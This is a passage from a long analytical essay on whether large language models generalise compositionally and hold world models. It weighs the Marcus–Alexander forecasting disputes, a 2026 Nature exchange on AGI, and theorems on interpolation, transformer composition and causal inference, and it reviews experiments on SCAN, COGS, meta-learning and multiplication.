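A developer could accept much of what Marcus says about generalisation and still carry on, because failure on tasks far outside training matters little if training includes every kind of task that customers want done. Developers already work this way to some extent by building reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings with an automatic check on the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that, from what he hears, every AI company has teams producing new environments. As Patel explained the approach, if winning programming contests does not give a model good judgement about a codebase, developers can add environments that reward good judgement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer within a couple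 of years, though he also expects its abilities to stay uneven.

Sutton objects that the world is too big for training data to cover in advance. An employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which no one could have put into the training data beforehand. A bookkeeper, for example, learns that a certain supplier always bills twice. A proponent can answer that such details belong in the prompt, so the objection holds only to the extent that a model can't learn what it needs from notes.

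Sutskever illustrates his worry about narrow practice by comparing two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that current models are an even more extreme case of the first. He also suspects that developers, perhaps unintentionally, take ideas for training environments from the tests they want models to do well on. That would explain why models do better on tests than in use.

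The argument from coverage is also limited by the number of possible combinations. Suppose a picture may contain any of 1,000 characters, each with one of 100 unusual features. There are then 100,000 possibilities for a single character and 10^25 for a row of five, too many for any training set to include. A model that draws such scenes reliably has to combine characters and features that appeared separately in its training data, so the argument presupposes a good deal of compositional generalisation. It is more convincing for continual learning and for unfamiliar domains, where developers may be able to foresee what customers will need.

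### Standards that people do not meet

Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3. She got 73 per cent right, against 63 per cent for GPT-3, and Alexander asked whether she had a world model. He also cites the Soviet psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the man said that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concludes that people build a clean ability to reason from premises out of weaker abilities, with help from a culture that practises abstract thought, rather than being born with it.

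One child's score is only anecdotal evidence, and the peasant may have reasoned well. He said he would believe an old man who had been there, which suggests that he was refusing an unsupported premise. Still, the comparison shows that silly errors do not prove a system lacks a world model. It does not show whether LLMs and five-year-olds err for the same reasons. Sutskever, who has a strong motive to believe in neural networks, thinks the human case is different. He told Patel that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and would not make the mistakes that AI systems make.

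### The exchange in Nature

In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, took up this disagreement about standards in Nature, arguing that current LLMs already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth across domains and strong performance within them. They infer it from three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, much as people infer it in one another. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The middle tier is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary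 discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best LLMs have passed the lower two tiers.

Chen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing LLMs with humans. To the objection that LLMs state falsehoods, they reply that people have false memories and biases. To the objection that LLMs have no body, they reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In their view, a mind need not be perfect, master every subject or work like a human brain. They also think industry leaders confuse intelligence with profitability when they demand perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody requires of an individual person.

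Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and, at greater length, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that success on well-known tests is a weaker standard. Their main argument is that similar outputs can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them, yet nobody credits pigeons with flexible reasoning for this. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and people often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement or lower their confidence, while the LLMs tended to answer confidently.

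Much of this is compatible with the view of Chen and colleagues, who already say that intelligence need not work in the human way and so can accept that the processes differ. A different process counts against their view only if it generalises worse, and then the difference should show up in behaviour on some further test. The study of news sources found such a difference in the LLMs' overconfidence, which was not visible in their final verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also point to small economic effects, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in ten years. This is weak evidence against a claim about intelligence, because firms can be slow to use a capable system, and the estimate is itself a forecast.

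The two sides directly disagree about whether the existing evidence of breadth extends far enough beyond familiar material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have the stronger argument about tests that developers can train towards, but they would need to say which further test would change their minds. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, the dispute about missing capacities would remain unsettled, because a system could meet their standard for AGI and still learn nothing from being used.

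### Marcus's lists and Alexander's reply

Another way to compare the two camps is by their public forecasts. In 2020 Marcus published errors by GPT-2, including a failure to add 2 and 1, and suggested that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 got most of his examples right, so he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis found new ones. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander described a cycle in which someone releases a model, Marcus finds trivial tasks that supposedly need true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the search for failures begins again. The cycle has continued with GPT-4, which solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*.

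Alexander thought the trend pointed towards the scaling hypothesis. GPT-2 had about one billion adjustable numbers and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible". By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He could not see how anyone could conclude from this that a still larger system would fail.

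Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that what mattered was whether the general kind of failure came back, not whether particular strings of words still caused it. He granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no sign that the underlying problem, the lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. He offered to bet that within a day of getting GPT-4 he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to find such failures. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also protested that he had never claimed the failures *prove* that statistical AI is a dead end.

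Both men expected old errors to disappear and new ones to turn up, and both were right. Neither a list of corrected errors nor a list of new ones can therefore settle their disagreement. It would help to know how hard the failures are to find. If a tester generates new random problems by the same procedure each year, the share that models fail can be compared over time, whereas someone as skilled as Marcus at finding failures will find some as long as any remain.

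### The bet on image models

In June 2022 Alexander made a bet with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just appeared, and it tended to include the right objects and details but combine them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. Vitor thought they reflected a fundamental problem, the lack of a world model, and that solving them would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

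Under the terms of the bet in Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right in every detail. One prompt was for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Another was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail.

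| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022, when he counted three successes. Readers objected, and evaluators at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat. By June 2025 little dispute remained. Gwern, the agreed judge, was not neutral on scaling, but Marcus also accepted that Alexander had won, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025).

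Marcus rejected Alexander's statement that AI had mastered composition in images, because the prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, perhaps with many custom-made variants. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite manage a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person who can't keep all of a long instruction in mind after hearing it once.

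Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he offers this prompt as an example of its improvement over DALL-E 2. Success on short novel scenes and failure on crowded ones suggest that the capacity is weak rather than absent. But the crowded prompts in Marcus's test also included strange things, such as a bicycle without wheels, so either the number of parts or the lack of resemblance to ordinary pictures could explain the failures. The bet also didn't isolate the effect of scale, because it concerned only what the best model could do in 2025, whether the improvement came from size, design or training method.

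### Walls and deadlines

Marcus's best-known forecast is his 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong if read as a prediction that progress would stop. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. Marcus has since described his claim more narrowly, writing in a comment at Astral Codex Ten that his main point was that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (confident false statements) or reasoning. Nobody has tested this cleanly, because developers also changed their training methods. The Transformer article credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for much of the recent progress in reasoning. That supports Marcus on the limits of adding data, but developers added another form of training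 rather than the explicit world models he recommends.

He also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and R&D World reports a considerable backlash at its launch. But disappointment depends partly on expectations, so the backlash is better evidence about OpenAI's publicity than about a limit to scaling. His forecast that failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 can't be checked for more than a year.

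Proponents have tended to expect progress too early. The "few months" Alexander predicted took about two and a half years by his own scoring. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows 85 forecasters giving a 90 per cent chance of success that year, and users of prediction markets gave 62 per cent. Surge AI judged that no model had succeeded. According to Vitor, Alexander had also expected GPT-like models with 100 trillion adjustable numbers by about 2022.

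In his 2022 reply to Marcus, Alexander attached probabilities to five longer-range forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% |
| Before 2030, one makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| AGI, when it comes, descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
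| The same, and without a paradigm shift centred on neurosymbolic systems | 66% |
| The same, and with no further paradigm shift beyond bare necessities such as sensors and longer inputs | 40% |

He thought the simplest version of the scaling story was more likely than not to fail, which puts him closer to his opponent than the tone of the exchange suggests.

Sutskever, whose own work helped to establish scaling, now says much the same. He told Patel in November 2025 that an age of research had run from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and that the field was returning to research "just with big computers". Text for pretraining is finite, and he said a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling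 will keep bringing improvements but something important will still be missing. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue different ideas, so he has an interest in this view, just as Brockman has in the opposite one. Sutskever does not endorse Marcus's remedy, though. People can learn mathematics and programming, which evolution cannot have prepared them for, and this suggests to him that some better principle of machine learning exists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

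### What a forecasting record can settle

The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts that state probabilities, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecast of 90 per cent for 2023 scores 0.81, and the forecast of 62 per cent scores 0.38. Scores over many questions would show whose forecasts deserve more trust, but there are too few forecasts so far, and Marcus's mostly come without probabilities. The record does suggest, as a rough rule, that a specific error that critics publish will probably disappear, though later than enthusiasts expect.

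A good record would still not show how the systems work, because a model that interpolates among more and more examples and a model that is acquiring a general method would both correct old errors year after year. Someone who held either theory could have won Alexander's bet. The theories lead to different forecasts only for new material at a stated distance from the old. Alexander and Marcus could, for instance, agree on a procedure for generating random scenes, keep the prompts secret, and each write down the success rate he expects for scenes with three, six and twelve parts.

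## What mathematics proves about interpolation, composition and causes

To forecast how a model will do on new material, we need to know how far that material lies from the training data. Geometry offers an exact test of whether a case falls inside or outside that data. Mathematicians have also proved limits on what a transformer can compute before it answers, and on what anyone can learn about causes from observation alone. How far these results apply to LLMs depends on the assumptions behind them.

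### Why nearly every test case lies outside the hull

A point lies in the convex hull, the region inside the rubber band, exactly when it is a weighted average of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A few dozen examples enclose most of the region that new ones come from when each example consists of two measurements, but almost none of it when each consists of hundreds.

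Suppose that every example has $d$ measurements, each a random number between 0 and 1, and that there are $N$ training examples. On one measurement, a new example falls within the training range unless it has the highest or the lowest of all $N+1$ values, so it does so with probability $(N-1)/(N+1)$. The probability that it does so on every measurement is

$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 measurements, a new point has a 99.8 per cent chance of falling within the examples' range on each measurement, but only about a 13.5 per cent chance of doing so on all of them. The chance of lying in the hull is lower still, because a point can be within range on every measurement and still be outside the hull. Here it is zero, because a thousand points span at most 999 dimensions and a new random point will miss that space, just as a fourth random point in a room will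 miss the flat triangle formed by the first three. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that the hull test becomes useless once the dimensions outnumber the examples.

Collecting more data does little to bring new points inside the convex hull of the training data when the dimension $d$ is high. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball, which shows that a new point will probably lie in the hull of $N$ earlier points only if $N$ exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. That is about 10^13 points for 100 dimensions and about 10^147 for 1,000. Structure in the data does not necessarily help either. Even if photographs vary in only a few underlying ways, the number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, and a single winding curve can spread through many dimensions.

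Even if a new case does not lie between old ones in raw pixels, it might do so in a network's internal representation of the input. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that represents each image as 512 numbers. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers, chosen at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Numbers kept | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR) | Larger photographs (ImageNet) |
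|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

They conclude that networks extrapolate in their learned representations too. However, the top row does not fully rule out the objection. If about ten features decide an answer, a model could interpolate in those while extrapolating in the other 500, and randomly chosen features may not be the ones that matter for the task. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires extrapolation even in a space of 64 features, but describes the extent of that extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

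The geometric sense of interpolation therefore can't settle the dispute, because it counts easy and hard cases alike as extrapolation. It can't support either the critics' claim that LLMs merely interpolate or the proponents' claim that extrapolation is an achievement.

### Two lookups in one pass

For composition, the theorems concern a much narrower task than compositional generalisation, namely applying one function to the result of another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen") and then the mothers' professions ("Helen is a doctor"). The question is what John's mother does. They prove that a single transformer layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

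$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in each list, and $H$ is the number of attention heads, which gather information from other tokens in parallel. Each head produces $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each (this $d$ is unrelated to the dimensions of the hull). The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to store the list of professions if each of the $n$ mothers may have any of $n$ professions.

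The reason is that the layer needs the result of one lookup before it can start the other. At the token "John", each head takes a weighted average over the prompt, with weights that depend on what that token already contains. Within one layer, the token does not yet contain "Helen", so the head can't single out the line about Helen. It has to return a summary of all the professions, consisting of $d$ numbers plus one for the total weight. If the summaries from all the heads hold fewer bits than the list, two different lists must produce the same summaries, and the layer will answer wrongly for at least one of them.

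For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. A list of 4,096 mothers needs 49,152 bits, so the theorem sets no limit. A list of 8,192 needs 106,496 bits, a shortfall $R$ of 40,448. According to the theorem, the layer errs with a probability of at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, about 12.7 per cent, averaged over all possible lists and questions. This lower bound never exceeds one third, however long the list. Real layers may do considerably worse, because the proof allows for more efficient ways of storing information than attention uses.

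Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't hold for models with more than one layer, and LLMs have dozens. An early layer can attach "Helen" to "John", and a later one can use that link to find Helen's profession. But developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves that a version of the task remains hard if the chain of functions grows with the number of layers.

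Peng and colleagues also give an argument that applies to transformers with any fixed number of layers. A computer can reproduce such a transformer's pass over $N$ tokens using working memory that grows only as the logarithm of $N$. Most computer scientists believe that some tasks need more memory than that, such as working out whether any series of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. If this unproven belief is correct, the transformer cannot reliably solve those tasks in one pass once the problems exceed some unknown size. Peng and colleagues call such results "mere warnings".

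### What a chain of thought adds and costs

If a model is allowed to write "John's mother is Helen" first, the second lookup can start from a token that contains the name Helen. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute, for chains of thought of different lengths. The last column below ignores constant factors.

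| Length of chain for an input of $n$ tokens | What a suitable transformer can do | Tokens written if $n$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot follow every process that moves between a fixed set of states | 0 |
| $\log n$ | Little more, and nobody has identified a concrete problem where it helps | About 10 |
| $n$ | Follow any such process | 1,000 |
| $n^2$ | Decide whether a route exists in any network of one-way links | 1,000,000 |
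| Any fixed power of $n$ | Solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time | Depends on the power |

The first row again depends on standard conjectures. The positive results use a construction in which the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. They assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual transformer design. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

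Peng and colleagues proved a less encouraging theorem about long chains of functions. To compute them, a single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. For the layer in the example, this square root stays below 1 until the list has 65,536 entries, so the bound is no obstacle in practice.

These results count against the idea that the transformer's design rules out composition, because current LLMs write chains of thought. They fit better with the view that the number of available steps limits how much a model can compose. A model that has to answer immediately should fail on long enough chains of lookups, and the same model should do better if it can write down the intermediate results.

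### Why observation underdetermines causes

The limit on learning about causes comes from the data and would apply to any learner. Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how likely a disease is given a symptom, written $P(y \mid x)$. Doing covers questions such as whether an aspirin will cure my headache, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to the value $x$ from outside. Imagining covers questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache, which depends on what would have happened without it.

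An example shows how the first two levels differ. Here $X$ = 1 means that a person takes a vitamin pill, and $Y$ = 1 means that she is healthy. In one world, the pill affects health. Half the population takes it, and 80 per cent of those who do are healthy, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. In the other world, the pill has no effect, but healthy people are more likely to take it. Half the population is healthy, and 80 per cent of the healthy people take the pill, compared with 20 per cent of the rest.

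| | Pill affects health | Health affects pill-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill, healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Takes the pill, not healthy | 10% | 10% |
| No pill, healthy | 10% | 10% |
| No pill, not healthy | 40% | 40% |
| Healthy if everyone has to take the pill | 80% | 50% |

A survey of any size would give the same four percentages in both worlds. But making everyone take the pill would raise the share of healthy people from 50 to 80 per cent in the first world and would not change it in the second.

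Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is normal. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every system of causes, complete information at one level does not determine the answers at the levels above. The exceptions are so finely balanced that a system chosen at random has zero probability of being one. The researchers stress that more data of the same kind or more computing power would not help. A better network would not help either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that neural networks can express any such system of causes, but that the theorem still applies to them.

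Observations alone can leave much of a system's causal structure undetermined. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs systems in which all the variables always equal one another. One system has 21 variables and 100 possible causal links, each present or absent. All 2^100 versions produce identical observations, so a learner that only observes can do no better than guess among them. Ten experiments, each forcing one variable to 0 and recording the full results, are enough to find every link. Emadi designed these systems as a worst case, and in ordinary data the variables do not always agree. Observations determine the effects of interventions if every combination of values sometimes occurs, the sources of chance variation are independent, and the learner knows which variables directly affect which.

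### Text that reports experiments, and agents that perform them

The theorem would apply to a network trained on text if the text only recorded who took pills and who was healthy. But much text reports what happened after somebody acted, and a report of a trial in which a coin toss decided who got the pill contains information about the effect of giving it. Text also contains causal claims, and Bareinboim and colleagues show that partial knowledge of what affects what, combined with observations, is sometimes enough to work out the effect of an intervention nobody has tried.

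This reply refutes the argument that LLMs can't learn about causes because they learn from text. It does not show that they learn causal models, since an LLM could repeat the results of reported trials without being able to predict the result of a new one.

A system that acts can also gather its own evidence. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the level of doing, since the learner sees the results of its actions. An LLM that practises programming through reinforcement learning changes code and sees whether the program runs, which teaches it about interventions on code. It still has to rely on other people's reports to learn what vitamin pills do.

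### When a capable agent must have a causal model

Other researchers start from what an agent can do and infer what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions across a large range of changes to its environment, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment.

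The pill example shows how this works. An agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether an unseen person is healthy. An experimenter tells it that with probability $q$ an epidemic has made everyone ill, and that otherwise everyone has taken the pill. If the pill works, the chance that the person is healthy is $0.8(1-q)$, so a perfect agent guesses "healthy" until $q$ reaches 0.375. If the pill does nothing, the chance is $0.5(1-q)$, and the agent guesses "ill" whenever $q$ is above zero. The experimenter can therefore work out what the pill does by raising $q$ and noting where the guess changes. The proof applies the same idea to networks of causes.

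Richens and Everitt show that a perfect agent's decisions identify every cause that bears on its success, together with the probabilities. For an imperfect agent, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causes, but its error shrinks in step with the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every local change to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters one variable without reference to the others.
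- The best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision does not itself affect the environment. This covers diagnosis, for example, but not driving.
- The environment is not one of the finely balanced exceptions.

Richens and Everitt expected that the third assumption could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so. The first assumption is much more demanding. No test of an LLM comes close to covering every change to every variable, so nobody can use the theorem to conclude that an existing LLM has a complete causal model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined. An agent trained only on the survey of pill-takers would have this problem.

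Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with a variety of goals. Their agent has to reach goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence. It may fail more often than the best possible agent, but its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that agent's. The world model they reconstruct gives the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

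$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an action has its intended effect half the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the reconstructed probability is within about 0.105 of the truth for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, and within about 0.033 for one that can handle 501. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and infer from its choice which is more likely to succeed. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

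This proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states and follows fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment. The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities.

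The world model in this second theorem is also weaker than a full causal model. If two variables change at the same time, the agent may reach all its goals without knowing which of them affects the other. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to changed environments therefore requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An AI agent that completes long and varied tasks on a computer may have learned much about how computers respond and still be unable to tell which of the two stories about the pill is true.

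Proponents can use these theorems to argue that capable agents will acquire world models, whatever their design. Critics can reply that LLMs do not generalise widely enough to meet the theorems' conditions. But failing to meet them doesn't prove that an agent has no world model, because it may have a good one and plan badly with it. The theorems also don't address Marcus's complaint about explicit records. They show that someone could work out a model from the agent's behaviour, which can be true even if nothing inside the agent resembles a database that a program could query and correct.

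### What a network can express and what training finds

When Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve a problem, they show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. In Marcus's 1998 network, for example, back-propagation never found the weights for copying. The impossibility proofs do not have this limitation, because no amount of training can give a network an ability that its design excludes.

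Some recent theorems address learning directly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies which tasks transformers can carry over from short inputs to longer ones. In its idealised model, the amount of information that passes from the first half of an input to the second grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires far more information, so this simple task is not among those that carry over. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) claims that training can produce step-by-step reasoning that works on longer problems than those in the training data.

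Any such proof has to specify the task, the network and the training procedure. Nobody has a comparable description of the text, human feedback and practice problems used to train a commercial LLM. But researchers can train networks on artificial tasks in which they know every example, hold back certain combinations, and observe which rule the network learns.

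## What models trained on artificial tasks learn to combine

A network trained from scratch on an invented language or puzzle has seen only the examples its experimenters generated, so any combination they left out is certainly new to it. But most of these networks are tiny and have learned nothing else, which makes it hard to tell what their results mean for commercial models.

### SCAN and the verb "jump"

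Lake and Baroni tested their point about "dax" on neural networks with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network has to translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walking steps. They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and dominated machine translation before transformers. The table gives the best result from the 180 configurations they tried in each experiment.

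| Commands kept out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The result on the random fifth is a real success. One network reached about 93 per cent accuracy after training on only 4 per cent of the commands (about 840). But when the test commands are chosen at random, few of their parts are new. Even when the network trained on only 2 per cent of the commands, every test phrase without "and" or "after" also occurred in training, eight times on average. The network could therefore do well by joining large pieces of its training commands.

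The network saw "turn left" and "jump" many times on their own, but never with "twice" or "and". However, "walk left" and many other commands also require a left turn, so the network was trained to produce that action in many contexts. It was trained to produce a jump only in response to the single word "jump". Marcus's 1998 network failed in a similar way on a digit that had always been 0 in training. Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal representations of the commands, and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", while "jump" was not close to any other command.

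When Lake and Baroni added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 per cent with 8 examples, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner who understood "twice" as an operation on any verb would not need 32 examples. They conceded that the original test, without these examples, may give a network too little information, since nothing in training indicated that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. Networks made odd errors even where accuracy was high. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

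Later work gave more mixed results. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", and found considerable but not systematic generalisation. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported substantially better results on "jump" from a network that handles word order and word meaning separately. Convolutional networks, best known from image recognition, also did better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

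### COGS and the details of training

In 2020 Kim and Linzen published COGS, a test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, "hedgehog" may appear in training only as the subject of a sentence, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the network then has to translate "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences but only 16 to 35 per cent on the new combinations.

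A year later Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised the figure for transformers from 35 to 81 per cent by changing such things as how the network encodes the positions of words, how it scales its inputs and how long it trains. None of these changes gives the network rules of grammar, so the earlier low scores were partly due to poor training choices. Most of the remaining errors came from sentences with new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. The transformers were much better at using known nouns in new roles.

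More data and larger models had mixed effects in this period. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks on turning questions into database queries. New combinations remained hard at every training set size, though more examples kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which Qiu and colleagues tested pretrained language models of different sizes on tasks of this type. After further training on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. With only examples in the prompt, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still not as well as smaller models with the extra training.

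### Practice in composing

In the SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many learning environments with similar rules, so that it might discover what they have in common. They tried this in a 2023 Nature study and called the method meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small problems, each in its own invented language. In one language "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", so that "dax fep" means three red circles. In the next, the words had other meanings, so memorising them did not help. The network received a few example phrases with their translations and had to translate new ones.

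Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the network the same test, in a language the network had not been trained on. Both got slightly more than 80 per cent right. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but that is less impressive because some of its training answers deliberately included the kinds of errors people make.

The training may have supplied the skill, since each of the 100,000 problems was an exercise in combining known parts. People don't take such a course before learning what "dax twice" means, although growing up surrounded by a language that works this way makes the difference smaller. The study is still evidence against the view that a standard network can acquire this ability only if someone builds symbols and rules into it. But the ability didn't extend far beyond what the network had practised. Versions trained for SCAN and COGS handled known words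 in new roles with error rates below 1 per cent, but failed on longer action sequences and new sentence structures.

### Multiplication as a graph

*Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, examined the question in LLMs using multiplication, a task people learn at school. To multiply 7 by 49, a pupil works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes that before the 3 to get 343. Dziri and colleagues represented such calculations as graphs, with a node for every intermediate number and arrows to it from the numbers it depends on. Factors with more digits make the graph wider and deeper.

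GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4 per cent of the time. Errors that accumulate over many steps would explain some of the drop. Multiplying two three-digit numbers involves nine products of single digits. If all the errors came from those products, GPT-4 would get each one right about 94 per cent of the time, and would get all 16 products in the four-digit task right about 39 per cent of the time. This estimate is crude because it ignores the additions, but it is far above the observed 4 per cent.

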